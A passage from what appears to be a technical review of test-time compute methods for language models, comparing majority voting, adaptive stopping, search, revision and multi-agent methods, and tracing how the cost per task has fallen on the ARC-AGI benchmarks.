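According to Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck's figures, VARC scored 34.9% with 86.5 GPU-hours of pretraining and short training on each puzzle, and 34.4% when it started from random weights and trained longer on each puzzle. Pretraining therefore saved about 27 minutes of GPU time per puzzle, so it reduces total compute only when there are more than about 194 puzzles.

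An adapter for one ARC-AGI puzzle has almost no chance to make up for the compute used to train it through reuse, since it serves only one to three test grids and the next puzzle has a different rule. In the BIG-Bench Hard tests, one adapter usually served 240 questions. Similarly, a company that sorts thousands of documents by the same in-house rules could train an adapter once and keep using it. Because adapters leave the main weights unchanged, a server can also hold one copy of the model and a small adapter for each customer.

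Some costs still grow with the number of users. *Continual-ARC* reports the costs of a method that trains a model on labels bought from a stronger model. Training took 262.8 H100-hours for one user and 368.4 for four, so GPU time per user fell by almost two thirds. The total cost of labels rose from $71 to $344, or from $71 to $86 per user.

For a problem like TTT-Discover's, the useful product is the solution. Nobody needs the updated weights again, so it doesn't matter how they would perform on later questions. If the solution is a faster program, each run saves compute, which can offset the compute used for training.

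## Which method buys the most at a given budget?

Majority voting is hard to beat when each question gets only a few samples. With more compute, changing how much each question gets often helps more than changing the method. Stopping the vote once the answers agree has cut the number of samples to about a third, with almost no loss of accuracy. Few studies have compared several methods on the same questions, and they disagree about whether the best method depends on how hard a question is.

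### Choosing a strategy by difficulty in 2024

Snell and colleagues sampled 2,048 answers to each of 500 MATH questions and sorted the questions into five equal groups by how often the model was right. For each group and budget, they found the best setting on half the questions, tested it on the other half, then swapped the halves.

They did this separately for search and for revision. For search, they chose among best-of-n, beam search and lookahead search. For revision, they chose how to divide the budget between revising an answer repeatedly and starting new ones. They never chose between search and revision, so the results don't show which suits a given question better.

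As with search, the best setting for revision depended on how hard the question was. Easy questions did best when the whole budget went to one chain of revisions, while harder ones needed a mix of revisions and new attempts. The revision model turned about 38% of its right answers into wrong ones, so a verifier or a vote had to choose the answer from all the versions in a chain. Search made little progress on the hardest fifth of the questions, whatever the setting.

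The fourfold saving from search, described earlier, is in the number of samples needed to reach about the same accuracy. Revision saved about as much, since it did better with 64 samples than best-of-n did with 256. Both baselines used a verifier, so neither result measures the saving over plain voting.

The saving also leaves out the 2,048 samples per question used to estimate difficulty, which were needed even in the version that didn't use the right answers. With those included, the revision system used 2,112 samples per question, about eight times the baseline's 256. Snell and colleagues point out that a real system could reuse the samples to answer the question, but saving 192 samples matters little after drawing 2,048. The fourfold figure is better read as the saving that would be possible if estimating difficulty took no compute.

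### Eight models with eight samples each

*The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) compared majority voting, beam search, and voting among only the shortest or only the longest answers. It tested eight open models with 7 to 235 billion parameters on AIME 2024, the two halves of AIME 2025, and GPQA, generating over 30 billion tokens. Its beam search had no verifier and kept the partial answers to which the model assigned the highest probability.

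The table shows some of their results as the number of problems solved out of the 60 in the two years of AIME. Voting used eight samples, and beam search kept eight partial answers. The last column gives the results of using whichever parallel attempt finishes first.

| Model | Voting | Beam search | First to finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 49 | 41 | 47 |
| QwQ-32B | 49 | 41 | 45 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 49 | 43 | 46 |
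| Qwen3-32B | 51 | 47 | 24 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 39 | 18 | 39 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 23 | 15 | 15 |

Voting had the highest score, or tied for it, in 25 of the 32 combinations of model and benchmark. Beam search usually generated about as many tokens as voting and beat it only twice. Widening the beam mostly lowered accuracy.

Agarwal and colleagues divide the reasoning models into two types. For short-horizon models such as DeepSeek-R1, shorter answers to the same problem were usually at least as accurate as longer ones. Long-horizon models such as Qwen3-32B did better with short answers on easy problems and long answers on hard ones. On hard problems, Qwen3-32B was right in 45% of its long answers and 22% of its short ones, while DeepSeek-R1 was right in 48% of its long answers and 61% of its short ones.

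They attribute the difference to the reinforcement learning algorithm used in training, since GRPO, which was used to train DeepSeek-R1, is known to be biased by answer length. This explanation is plausible, but the six reasoning models they compared also differ in many other ways. One of the three long-horizon models, a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, scored almost the same on hard problems with long answers (34%) as with short ones (33%).

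With plenty of compute, they recommend voting among as many samples as possible, whatever the model. With little compute, they recommend using whichever attempt finishes first from a short-horizon or non-reasoning model, and a single ordinary answer from a long-horizon one. These recommendations are the same for easy and hard problems, and the paper concludes that the best strategy doesn't depend on difficulty, although its abstract lists difficulty among the things to consider. That conclusion doesn't contradict Snell's results, because the 2025 comparison included neither revision nor search with a verifier.

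Stopping at the first finished answer saves a lot of waiting compared with voting, but perhaps only a quarter of the compute. For QwQ-32B, the first of eight parallel attempts to finish averaged 9,600 tokens. By then, all eight together would have generated about 77,000 tokens, compared with 106,000 for voting. The reported total is only 10,400, so it seems to leave out most of the text in the abandoned attempts.

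### Voting against groups of agents

Wunderlich and colleagues compared 34 configurations, covering voting, self-refinement, debate and mixture-of-agents. They ran Llama 3.1 70B on 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multi-subject multiple-choice test, with budgets of up to about 20 times the estimated time for a single chain of thought. They also checked some results with the 8-billion-parameter Llama and on BIG-Bench Hard.

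| Method | Best configuration | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single chain of thought | one answer | 64.3% |
| Majority voting | 10 answers | 68.7% |
| Debate | 4 agents, 2 rounds | 70.0% |
| Mixture-of-agents | 5 copies, 4 layers | 71.4% |

Self-refinement scored below the single chain of thought at every setting. Debate beat voting by 1.3 points and mixture-of-agents beat voting by 2.7, but both leads are within the margin of error. The best mixture-of-agents configuration also used far more operations than one would expect from its estimated time.

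The evidence for mixture-of-agents is stronger in a smaller configuration, with three copies and two layers, which scored 70.1%. Three copies write answers, and a fourth call reads all three and writes the final one. If all answers are equally long, this takes $3 + (1 + 3) = 7$ times as many operations as a single answer, fewer than the 10 votes that scored 68.7%. The 1.4-point lead is still only 14 questions out of 1,000. Wunderlich and colleagues recommend voting for budgets of up to three times a single answer, which are too small for mixture-of-agents, and report that mixture-of-agents achieves most of its gain at about five times.

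Accuracy depended much more on the quality of the first drafts than on that of the final merge. In the largest configuration, using the 8-billion-parameter model only for the merge lowered accuracy from 71.4% to 69.6%, while using it for all the drafts lowered accuracy to 52.9%.

The evidence for debate is weaker. Accuracy rose with up to four agents and then fell, and extra rounds didn't reliably help. *Multi-LLM-Agents Debate* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) tested five debate systems on nine benchmarks and found that they didn't consistently beat simpler single-agent methods, even with more compute. Debate was also less accurate than voting on GSM8K in Huang's 2023 test.

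Wunderlich and colleagues also measured which questions gained from extra compute. They sorted the questions by how many of 20 single answers were right, then averaged the results of all the configurations in each budget range.

| Compute relative to one answer | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 94.4% | 53.0% | 8.4% |
| 1–5× | 95.6% | 58.6% | 13.6% |
| 15–20× | 96.6% | 61.5% | 17.4% |

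Easy questions gained only 2.2 points, so most of the extra compute used on them was wasted. More than half of the gain on medium and hard questions came from the first step up in budget.

### Stopping when the votes agree

The simplest way to avoid this waste is to draw answers a few at a time and stop when the leader is unlikely to lose. Aggarwal, Madaan and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Sample Step by Step*, called this Adaptive-Consistency. Suppose the most common answer has $v_1$ votes and the runner-up has $v_2$. If every split between the two was equally likely beforehand, the probability that the leader really is the model's more likely answer is

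$$\frac{\int_0^{1/2} q^{v_2}(1-q)^{v_1}\,dq}{\int_0^{1} q^{v_2}(1-q)^{v_1}\,dq}$$

where $q$ is the runner-up's true share of the votes that go to either of them. Sampling stops when this probability passes 95%, or after 40 samples. Three votes to none gives 93.75%, so the system draws another answer. Four to none gives 96.9%, and it stops. After one dissenting vote the leader needs six votes, and after two it needs eight.

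Across 17 reasoning and programming benchmarks and three models of the time, the method used 3.3 times fewer samples on average than voting with a fixed number of samples, and accuracy fell by less than 0.1 points. The saving depended on how often a model's samples gave the same answer. GPT-3.5 Turbo needed 10 samples on average instead of 40, while the weaker Vicuna-13B needed 21.7.

This rule reduces the compute that voting uses but doesn't raise its maximum accuracy, because it stops just as readily when the sampled answers agree but are wrong. It also increases latency, since the system has to generate some answers before deciding whether to draw more.

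In *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026) tested adaptive stopping on five recent reasoning models. They counted the tokens each method generated to get 99% of the way from the accuracy of a single answer to the level at which voting stops improving. With GPT-OSS-120B on FrontierScience-Olympiad, a set of hard science questions, Adaptive-Consistency took 0.29 times as many tokens as plain voting, a multiplier of about 3.4. But across three of the models and four benchmarks, it failed to reach the target in 2 of 12 settings. A stricter rule, which waits for a whole batch of answers to agree, generally did worse because hard questions rarely produce such a batch.

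The paper's own method, prefix consistency, favors answers the model can reproduce. It cuts each chain of thought three quarters of the way through and has the model write the ending again. If both endings give the same answer, that answer gets a full vote. If they differ, each answer gets a fraction of a vote, one eighth in the strongest version. On the science questions, GPT-OSS-120B reproduced right answers 66% of the time and wrong ones 22%.

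This can increase the maximum accuracy voting can reach, as well as save compute. On a question with only two possible answers and those rates of return, the right answer would win a large enough vote whenever more than about 25% of the first answers were right, compared with more than 50% for plain voting.

Prefix consistency reached the 99% target with a median of 4.6 times fewer tokens than voting, and 21 times fewer at best. The high target inflates these multipliers. In the FrontierScience test with GPT-OSS-120B, voting needed 107,000 tokens per question to get 90% of the way and 2.5 million to get 99% of the way, and the extra tokens raised accuracy by only 1.5 points. When the curve is this flat, any method with a slightly higher ceiling reaches the target with far fewer tokens. Adaptive-Consistency was the better choice where a single answer was already nearly as accurate as the vote,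 as for Nemotron3-30B on AIME 2025.

### Stopping weak attempts early

Another option is to abandon an attempt while the model is still writing it. DeepConf, the confidence method from Fu and colleagues, has an online version that does this:

1. Write 16 complete answers to the question.
2. Find the lowest average confidence over any 2,048 consecutive tokens in each answer.
3. Set a threshold from these values. The aggressive setting takes it from the top 10% of the 16 answers, and the cautious setting from the top 90%.
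4. Write further answers, and abandon each one as soon as its confidence over the last 2,048 tokens falls below the threshold.
5. Stop altogether when the leading answer has a large enough share of the confidence-weighted vote, or when the budget runs out.

Fu and colleagues report that their method uses up to 84.7% fewer tokens than full parallel sampling, a multiplier of about 6.5. That best case is measured against a very large vote. The method always completes the first 16 answers, so it saves nothing for someone who would have stopped at 16 votes. The 99.9% on AIME 2025 described earlier came from the offline version, which writes all 512 answers in full and so doesn't get this saving.

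### Sharing 1,600 samples among 100 problems

Suppose 100 problems, each with two possible answers, share a budget of 1,600 samples. Each sample is right with probability 95% on the 60 easy problems, 60% on the 30 close ones, and 40% on the 10 misleading ones.

The even plan gives every problem 16 votes. The adaptive plan starts with four samples per problem, or 400 in total. If all four agree, it accepts the answer; otherwise it draws 26 more. All four agree 81% of the time on an easy problem and 16% of the time on a close or misleading one, since $0.6^4 + 0.4^4 = 0.155$. On average, about 45 problems go on to the second round, for a total of about 1,570 samples.

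| Problems | Solved with 16 votes each | Average samples, adaptive plan | Solved, adaptive plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 easy | 60.0 | 9 | 60.0 |
| 30 close | 23.6 | 26 | 25.6 |
| 10 misleading | 2.1 | 26 | 1.5 |
| All 100 | 85.7 | 16 | 87.1 |

The adaptive plan solves 1.3 more problems with slightly fewer samples. To do as well, the even plan would need about 27 votes per problem, or 2,700 samples, so the compute multiplier is about 1.7. The saving in samples comes entirely from the easy problems. Votes are equally divided on close and misleading problems, so the adaptive plan has no way to separate the two. It uses about 260 samples on misleading problems and does worse on them than the even plan.

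Someone who knew each problem's type in advance could do much better with the same 1,600 samples. Taking five samples for each easy problem, 43 for each close one and one for each misleading one would solve 91.2 problems. More than half of the further gain comes from not voting on the misleading problems. But identifying those problems requires evidence beyond the model's own votes that its most common answer is wrong.

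### Predicting difficulty beforehand

A system could also estimate difficulty before it draws many samples. Earlier methods trained a separate model to predict how much compute a question would need, or worked out the allocation in a first stage. *Strategic Scaling of Test-Time Compute* (2025) instead uses bandit learning, a way of dividing tries among options whose rewards are unknown at first, to share compute across a set of questions. The paper argues that this avoids the separate first stage.

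A prediction saves compute overall only if it takes less compute than it saves. In the example above, the adaptive plan needed about 1,100 fewer samples than an even plan with the same accuracy, or about 11 fewer per problem. A predictor that first drew 20 answers per problem, as Wunderlich and colleagues did to sort their questions, would use more compute than it saved unless those answers also counted as votes. Predicting from the question alone takes far less compute but may miss problems that look easy and aren't.

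Adaptive allocation can also help when nothing can check the answers. *Allocation, Not Volume*, by Aboutorabi, de Rassenfosse and colleagues, tested three systems on 228 yes-or-no questions about events that were resolved after the models' training data ended. Two systems used a fixed method, one having a critic review each forecast and the other combining several forecasts. In the third, an orchestrating agent decided how to use the budget for each question. With gpt-5.4-mini, neither fixed system offered a better combination of cost and accuracy than the orchestrator at any point. This result covers only one model and one kind of task, but it is consistent with the maths results that splitting the budget evenly is wasteful.

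### The method families compared

The multipliers below are measured in different units and at different target accuracies, so small differences between them mean little. A dash means that no cited study gives a usable multiplier over voting at matched compute for that family of methods.

| Method family | What it needs | Where it leads | Compute multiplier over voting | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
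| Majority voting | Answers that a program can compare | Up to about 8–16 samples | 1, by definition | The most common answer is wrong |
| Stopping when votes agree | The same, with samples drawn in rounds | Budgets above about 4 samples, on mixed questions | 3.3 on average, in samples (Aggarwal and colleagues) | Early agreement on a wrong answer |
| Stopping weak attempts early | Token probabilities and 16 full answers | Well above 16 samples | Up to about 6.5, in tokens (Fu and colleagues) | The model is confidently wrong |
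| Prefix consistency | The ability to restart a chain of thought partway | Hard questions on which voting has levelled off | Median 4.6, in tokens, near voting's ceiling (Iwase and colleagues) | Wrong answers that the model reproduces |
| Small scorer that weights the vote | Training problems with known answers | From 2 samples upwards | — (2.2 to 5.6 points higher at nearly equal compute, Montgomery and colleagues) | Questions unlike the training problems |
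| Written checks | A model that can judge solutions | Several times the budget at which voting levels off | 1/64 to 1/4 when matching voting's best score (*When To Solve, When To Verify*) | Wrong answers that pass the check |
| Tree search with a learned verifier | Reliable scores for partial solutions | No clear range against voting | About 1 with the verifier counted (estimated from Wu and colleagues' figures) | Pruning the only sound branch |
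| Revision without outside feedback | A model trained to revise | Disputed | — (below a single answer for Wunderlich and colleagues, above voting for Sharma and Chopra under a tight token cap) | Right answers turned into wrong ones |
| Revision with tests or tools | Feedback from running or looking up something | Long tasks, until a run stops making progress | — | Persisting with a bad approach |
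| Mixture-of-agents | Room in the prompt for several drafts | About 5 times a single answer and above | No finite value: 2.7 points above voting's best, within the margin of error (Wunderlich and colleagues) | Weak drafts that the merge can't repair |
| Test-time training | Solved examples, or many similar questions | Puzzles with a new rule each time | — | Training on the model's own wrong answers, or on too few examples |

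## How fast has the cost per task fallen on ARC-AGI?

On ARC-AGI-1, the cost of scoring 87.5% fell from an estimated $4,560 per puzzle in December 2024 to $1.88 or less by February 2026. This drop of more than 2,400-fold in 14 months is far larger than the multiplier for any single inference method. But the $4,560 comes from one run that drew 1,024 samples per puzzle, using a version of o3 that OpenAI never released. Other starting points give a much smaller fall, in one case only threefold.

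### How ARC Prize works out the figure

ARC Prize calculates the cost per task by dividing the cost of a test run by the number of puzzles in it. This excludes the cost of training the model. For a commercial model, the cost of the run is roughly the number of tokens multiplied by a price per token. The smaller of the two o3 preview runs used 33.5 million tokens on 100 puzzles. At $80 per million tokens, that comes to $2,680, or $26.80 per puzzle.

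OpenAI's first reasoning models showed why scores needed to be reported with a cost figure. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results* reported that o1-preview was about as accurate as Claude 3.5 Sonnet on public puzzles (21.2% against 21%) but took 4.2 minutes per puzzle instead of 0.3. With o3, OpenAI could also raise the score just by drawing more samples. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) therefore required every result to include efficiency, and chose dollars as a starting point until the industry found a better measure.

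ARC Prize paid people roughly $5 per puzzle. Vahdati and colleagues estimate the human cost at only $0.30 to $0.60, based on one or two minutes of work at median wages, and conclude that AI systems cost 10 to 100 times as much as people for comparable performance. But Gemini 3 Flash is a counterexample in their own survey, which lists it at 84.7% on ARC-AGI-1 for $0.17 per puzzle. The average person solves about 76%.

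According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the charts show only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run. That limit averages $100 per puzzle for the 100 semi-private puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 and about $83 for the 120 in ARC-AGI-2. The run with 1,024 samples cost far more than the limit. Some of the costs shown are provisional because ARC Prize had to use the price of a related model.

### Scores and costs since December 2024

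Most of the 2026 figures below come from the survey by Vahdati and colleagues, which covers the field up to February 2026, so results dated "by February" appeared in that month or earlier. The o3 and o3-pro figures are from ARC Prize's *Which AI reasoning model is best*, and those for Claude Opus 5 are from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). AIgazine's *GPT-5.4 Models Lead ARC-AGI-2 Performance Rankings* and The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* are second-hand sources. The table leaves out contest systems such as NVARC and harnesses that outside developers build around commercial models.

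| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | Puzzles and verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dec 2024 | o3 preview, 6 samples | 75.7% at $26.80 | – | Semi-private, verified, cost estimated |
| Dec 2024 | o3 preview, 1,024 samples | 87.5% at $4,560 | – | Semi-private, verified, cost estimated |
| Apr 2025 | o3 (high) | 60.8% at $0.50 | – | Semi-private, verified |
| Mid-2025 | o3-pro (high) | 59.3% at $4.16 | – | Semi-private, verified |
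| Late 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | – | 37.6% at $2.20 | Semi-private, verified |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | – | 45.1% at $77.16 | Semi-private, verified |
| Dec 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 90.5% at $11.64 | 54.2% at $15.72 | Semi-private, verified |
| By Feb 2026 | Gemini 3 Flash | 84.7% at $0.17 | 33.6% at $0.23 | Semi-private, verified |
| By Feb 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.0% at $1.88 | 68.8% at $3.64 | Semi-private, verified |
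| By Feb 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think, new result | 96.0% at $7.17 | 84.6% at $13.62 | Semi-private, verified |
| Mar 2026 | GPT-5.4 | – | 74.0% at $1–2 | Second-hand, from ARC Prize's data |
| Mar 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | – | 83.3% | Second-hand, from ARC Prize's data |
| Jul 2026 | GPT-5.6 | above 90% | above 90% | Second-hand |
| Jul 2026 | Claude Opus 5 (max) | 97.5% | 90.4% | Semi-private, verified |

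The last rows list scores above 90% on ARC-AGI-2 but no exact costs. ARC Prize describes Opus 5 as slightly more expensive than earlier leaders with similar scores, while The Algorithmic Bridge calls GPT-5.6's cost per task "negligible".

### Three prices for the same run

ARC Prize verified GPT-5.2 Pro at 90.5% for $11.64 per task. A year earlier, the larger o3 run had scored 88% at an estimated $4,500 per task, so efficiency improved about 390 times. These figures come from ARC Prize's announcement, as quoted by Willison, a software developer who writes about language models.

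The $11.64 figure is based on a real model's prices, while the $4,500 figure is a token count multiplied by a different model's price, which has changed twice.

At launch, ARC Prize gave a cost only for the smaller runs. Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, noted that the 400 public puzzles cost $6,677. Those runs used 111 million tokens, which implies a price of $60 per million. The larger run used about 170 times as many tokens per puzzle. Sherwood News' *OpenAI's record-breaking test score might have cost $30,000 per puzzle* reports that the first estimate of its cost was about $3,400 per puzzle.

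In March 2025, ARC Prize switched to estimating o3's cost from the price of o1-pro, then OpenAI's most expensive model, which raised every estimate tenfold. Dataconomy's *OpenAI's o3 costs way way more than you think* (2025) reports that Mike Knoop, ARC Prize's co-founder, thought o1-pro was closer to o3's true cost because of the amount of inference compute involved. The philosopher Toby Ord had argued that o3's extreme cost made its score less impressive, and many people had told him that the price would soon come down. Ord (2025) checked and found that it had risen tenfold.

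In December 2025, ARC Prize changed to the price of o3-pro, $80 per million tokens, and the estimates dropped again. The token count stayed the same throughout:

| Price used | Per million tokens | 6 samples | 1,024 samples | Larger run against GPT-5.2 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At launch, December 2024 | $60 | $20 | $3,420 | 294× |
| o1-pro, from March 2025 | $600 | $201 | $34,200 | 2,938× |
| o3-pro, from December 2025 | $80 | $27 | $4,560 | 392× |

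The famous figure could therefore have been about 300 or about 3,000, depending on the month someone calculated it. ARC Prize's table still mixes two of these prices. It lists the smaller run on the public puzzles at $167 per puzzle, the o1-pro estimate. The same tokens would cost about $22 per puzzle at o3-pro's price.

Using a "pro" price may also overstate the cost. OpenAI may charge more per token for such models because they make parallel attempts that customers don't see. If so, applying that price to a token count that already includes all 1,024 samples would count some of the parallel work twice. The lowest of the three prices might be the fairest.

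### How much came from drawing fewer samples

Vahdati and colleagues argue that the 390-fold fall largely reflects less parallel sampling rather than more efficient reasoning. They compare the two o3 runs. Each sample was about 56,000 tokens long in both, so almost all of the difference in cost came from the number of samples. *OpenAI's smartest model could cost up to $30,000 per task* (Tom's Guide) quotes Ord's estimate that the larger run wrote 43 million words per puzzle, about as many as the Encyclopaedia Britannica contains.

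Going from 1,024 samples to 6 cuts the cost per task by a factor of 170, from $4,560 to $26.80. GPT-5.2 Pro's cost of $11.64 is lower by only a further factor of 2.3. If GPT-5.2 Pro also made only a few attempts, drawing fewer samples would account for most of the fall.

GPT-5.2 Pro probably made few attempts, although the survey infers this from o3's two settings, not from a sample count for GPT-5.2 Pro itself. At o3-pro's price, $11.64 buys about 145,000 tokens, enough for fewer than three attempts of the preview's length. Even if GPT-5.2 Pro's tokens were several times cheaper, $11.64 would not buy nearly 1,024 such attempts.

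Drawing fewer samples explains the lower cost much better than it explains the higher score. When the o3 preview drew 6 samples instead of 1,024, its score fell by 11.8 points. GPT-5.2 Pro cost less than half as much as the 6-sample run and scored 14.8 points higher. Cutting samples can't have produced that gain, so either each attempt was much more likely to be right or the system had become much better at choosing among its attempts.

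The survey calls the change engineering optimisation, which seems too dismissive to me. A model that needs three attempts where its predecessor needed a thousand is more efficient. The survey's warning does apply to treating the 390-fold fall as a measure of progress in inference methods, because GPT-5.2 Pro is a different underlying model and nobody ran either model with the other's method.

### The fall at a fixed score

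Measuring how fast cost has fallen requires holding the score fixed, and the rate depends greatly on which score is chosen. The next table compares the cost of each selected result in the series with the cost of a later model that scored at least as high. The last column converts each fall to a yearly rate, treating results from the survey as dated February 2026.

| Score to match | Starting point | Later model | Fall in cost | Per year |
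|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60.8% | o3 (high), $0.50 | Gemini 3 Flash, $0.17 | 3× | about 4× |
| 75.7% | o3 preview, 6 samples, $26.80 | Gemini 3 Flash, $0.17 | 158× | about 76× |
| 87.5% | o3 preview, 1,024 samples, $4,560 | GPT-5.2 Pro, $11.64 | 392× | 392× |
| 87.5% | o3 preview, 1,024 samples, $4,560 | Claude Opus 4.6, $1.88 | 2,426× | about 800× |

These falls are minimums in one respect, because the later model always scored higher than the earlier one. Gemini 3 Flash beat the released o3 by 24 points, and a setting with less reasoning might have matched o3's 60.8% for far less than $0.17. If the o3 preview's accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of its cost between its two runs, it would have needed about 300 samples, or $1,350 per puzzle, to match Flash's 84.7%. The fall in cost between the preview and Flash is therefore nearly 8,000-fold at Flash's score, compared with 158-fold at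 the preview's score.

The cost declines measured from the larger o3 run may also be far too large, because the preview may have needed far fewer than 1,024 samples to score 87.5%. OpenAI chose that number, and ARC Prize reported no run between 6 and 1,024 samples. If the preview had already come close to 87.5% with 100 samples, the right starting cost would be about $446, and the decline in cost to GPT-5.2 Pro would be 38-fold instead of 392-fold.

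Chance adds more uncertainty, because a score near 87.5% on 100 puzzles has a standard error of about 3 points. The preview's score rises only about 5 points for each tenfold increase in cost, so a 3-point difference in score corresponds to almost a fourfold difference in cost.

The cost per task can appear to fall sharply without any progress over time if the starting model is inefficient. The Decoder reports that o4-mini scored 21% on ARC-AGI-1 for about five cents per puzzle, while o1-pro cost around $11 per puzzle for a similar score. That is a 220-fold difference between two models that OpenAI was selling at the same time. o3-pro also cost eight times as much per puzzle as the released o3 and scored slightly lower.

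I would give the most weight to the table's 75.7% row. Its starting run drew only 6 samples, a number someone might use in practice, and even at the launch price of $20 per puzzle, the cost fell about 118-fold. That probably overstates the trend across ordinary commercial models, because the preview was an expensive showpiece.

Vahdati and colleagues list two other systems from 2025 with scores around that level. Both use a language model to search for a program or written rule that solves the puzzle. Berman's scored 79.6% at $8.42 per task, and Pang's scored 77.1% at $3.97. So better search around existing models had already produced part of the fall from $26.80 before Gemini 3 Flash brought the cost down to $0.17.

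### A shorter and steadier record on ARC-AGI-2

ARC-AGI-2 has no starting point like the thousand-sample run, and all its costs in the series come from a few months. GPT-5.2 Pro scored 54.2% at $15.72 per task in December 2025. About two months later, Opus 4.6 scored 68.8% at $3.64, a fourfold fall in cost despite the higher score. GPT-5.4 then reached 74.0% at $1 to $2, so the cost per task fell 8- to 16-fold from GPT-5.2 Pro in about three months.

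The fall in cost is steeper when measured from Gemini 3 Deep Think's first result, which was 45.1% at $77.16 per puzzle. At that price, the 120-puzzle run cost about $9,260, just under the leaderboard's limit. Opus 4.6 beat that score at one twenty-first of the cost. By February, Deep Think had reached 84.6% at $13.62 per puzzle, nearly double its first score at 82% lower cost.

The cost per task fell less near the bottom of the range. Chollet and colleagues report that the ordinary Gemini 3 Pro scored 31% at $0.81 per task. Gemini 3 Flash scored 33.6% at $0.23, about 3.5 times less.

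These drops in cost happened over periods too short to give a reliable yearly rate. If the fourfold drop between GPT-5.2 Pro and Opus 4.6 were repeated every two months, the cost would fall about 6,500-fold in a year. One model release can shift the whole series, and companies don't release models at regular intervals.

### Cheaper tokens, familiar puzzles and shorter reasoning

Price cuts lower the cost per task without saving compute, but prices can also rise. OODA Loop's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks* reports that Astra, OpenAI's flagship model from September 2026, costs 2.5 times as much per token as GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra used fewer tokens for a similar score on Artificial Analysis's general index, but the higher price more than cancelled the saving. In such cases, efficiency measured in dollars gets worse even though the model uses fewer tokens.

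Training on similar puzzles can also lower the cost. A model trained on many grid puzzles may recognise the type of rule quickly and so need fewer tokens and attempts. OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained the o3 preview on 75% of the public ARC-AGI-1 training puzzles. ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training, so there was no way to tell how much it had helped.

By early 2026, Chollet and colleagues had become more worried about this. They argue that leading models' reasoning still depends on how well their training covers the subject, and that this has led to new forms of benchmark contamination. The semi-private puzzles are unpublished, but ARC Prize has to send them to companies' servers to test commercial models, so there is some risk that they leak. A model can also become good at this style of puzzle without seeing any of the test puzzles.

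The falling cost on ARC-AGI-2 doesn't rule out this explanation. Its puzzles are harder than ARC-AGI-1's but use the same format, and the companies had months to prepare for them between the benchmark's release in March 2025 and the models of early 2026. A better test would be to run the same models on a new kind of puzzle and see whether the cost had fallen there too.

The third possibility, shorter reasoning, does save compute. On one ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, Chollet and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro needed 96 reasoning tokens, while Gemini 3 Deep Think used 138,000, over 1,400 times as many. They note that higher reasoning settings use more tokens even when a puzzle doesn't require them. Answering easy puzzles briefly could therefore cut a system's average cost sharply.

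Claude Opus 5's results suggest that little room for improvement is left on the older benchmark, ARC-AGI-1. The model scored 97.5% at both its high and max settings, so any extra reasoning at max did not raise its score. On ARC-AGI-2, it scored 88.3% at high and 90.4% at max, a difference of two or three puzzles.

The available figures aren't enough to separate these causes reliably. To do that, ARC Prize would need to publish each entry's input and output token counts, the price of each kind of token and the number of parallel attempts, as it partly did for the o3 preview. Even those figures wouldn't show the effect of training on similar puzzles.

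### ARC-AGI-3 counts moves

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the single puzzle with a game that has several levels and no instructions. The model has to work out the rules and the goal by acting and seeing what happens. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% with the Standard harness, in which the model carries forward its own notes. The whole semi-private run cost $26,098. If that run covered the 55 games mentioned in ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, the cost was about $475 per game.

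ARC-AGI-3 compares the number of actions a model takes with a human baseline, so the 62.7% isn't the share of puzzles solved. The same score on ARC-AGI-1 or ARC-AGI-2 would be the share of output grids that were exactly right, regardless of how many steps the model took to find them. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on ARC-AGI-3, although people can solve every game.

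Action efficiency also differs from compute efficiency, because thinking between moves doesn't count as an action. Suppose one model finishes a level in 40 moves and writes 1,000 tokens before each, while another takes 20 moves and writes 20,000 tokens before each. The second model gets the better score, even though it writes 400,000 tokens in total and the first writes 40,000.

Astra's total cost fell when it did more thinking per move. At medium effort with the Standard harness, it scored 38.6% for $48,090, nearly twice the cost of the max-effort run. According to ARC Prize, higher effort generally cost less because Astra finished the games in fewer actions, and so used fewer model calls and tokens. The usual pattern on ARC-AGI-1 is the reverse. There, the o3 preview cost 170 times as much to score 12 points higher.

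Results also depended on the harness. Astra's high-effort run scored 99.9% for $18,817 with a harness that preserves the model's reasoning between calls. R&D World reports that, at max effort with the same harness, Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of the levels it completed.

It is too early to calculate a fall in cost at Astra's level on ARC-AGI-3. The best verified score in July 2026 was Opus 5's 30.2%, less than half of Astra's score with the Standard harness. Before that, Opus 4.8 had cost more than $10,000 to run and scored 1.5%. ARC Prize then said it would cap the cost per game.

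## How fast has the inference scaling curve moved, and how much of that is owed to better methods?

On ARC-AGI, drawing fewer samples explains much of the fall in cost. Estimates of the fall on other benchmarks range from less than twofold to several hundredfold a year. Those that track the lowest cost of reaching a given score on maths and science questions are mostly between 5-fold and 13-fold a year. Excluding the effects of cheaper hardware and thinner profit margins leaves about 3-fold a year, and voting, verifiers and search account for very little of that.

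### What a fixed score costs

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest price that any provider charged for them. The token counts came from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. The prices, from April 2024 to November 2025, came from archived pages of Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models. They then fitted

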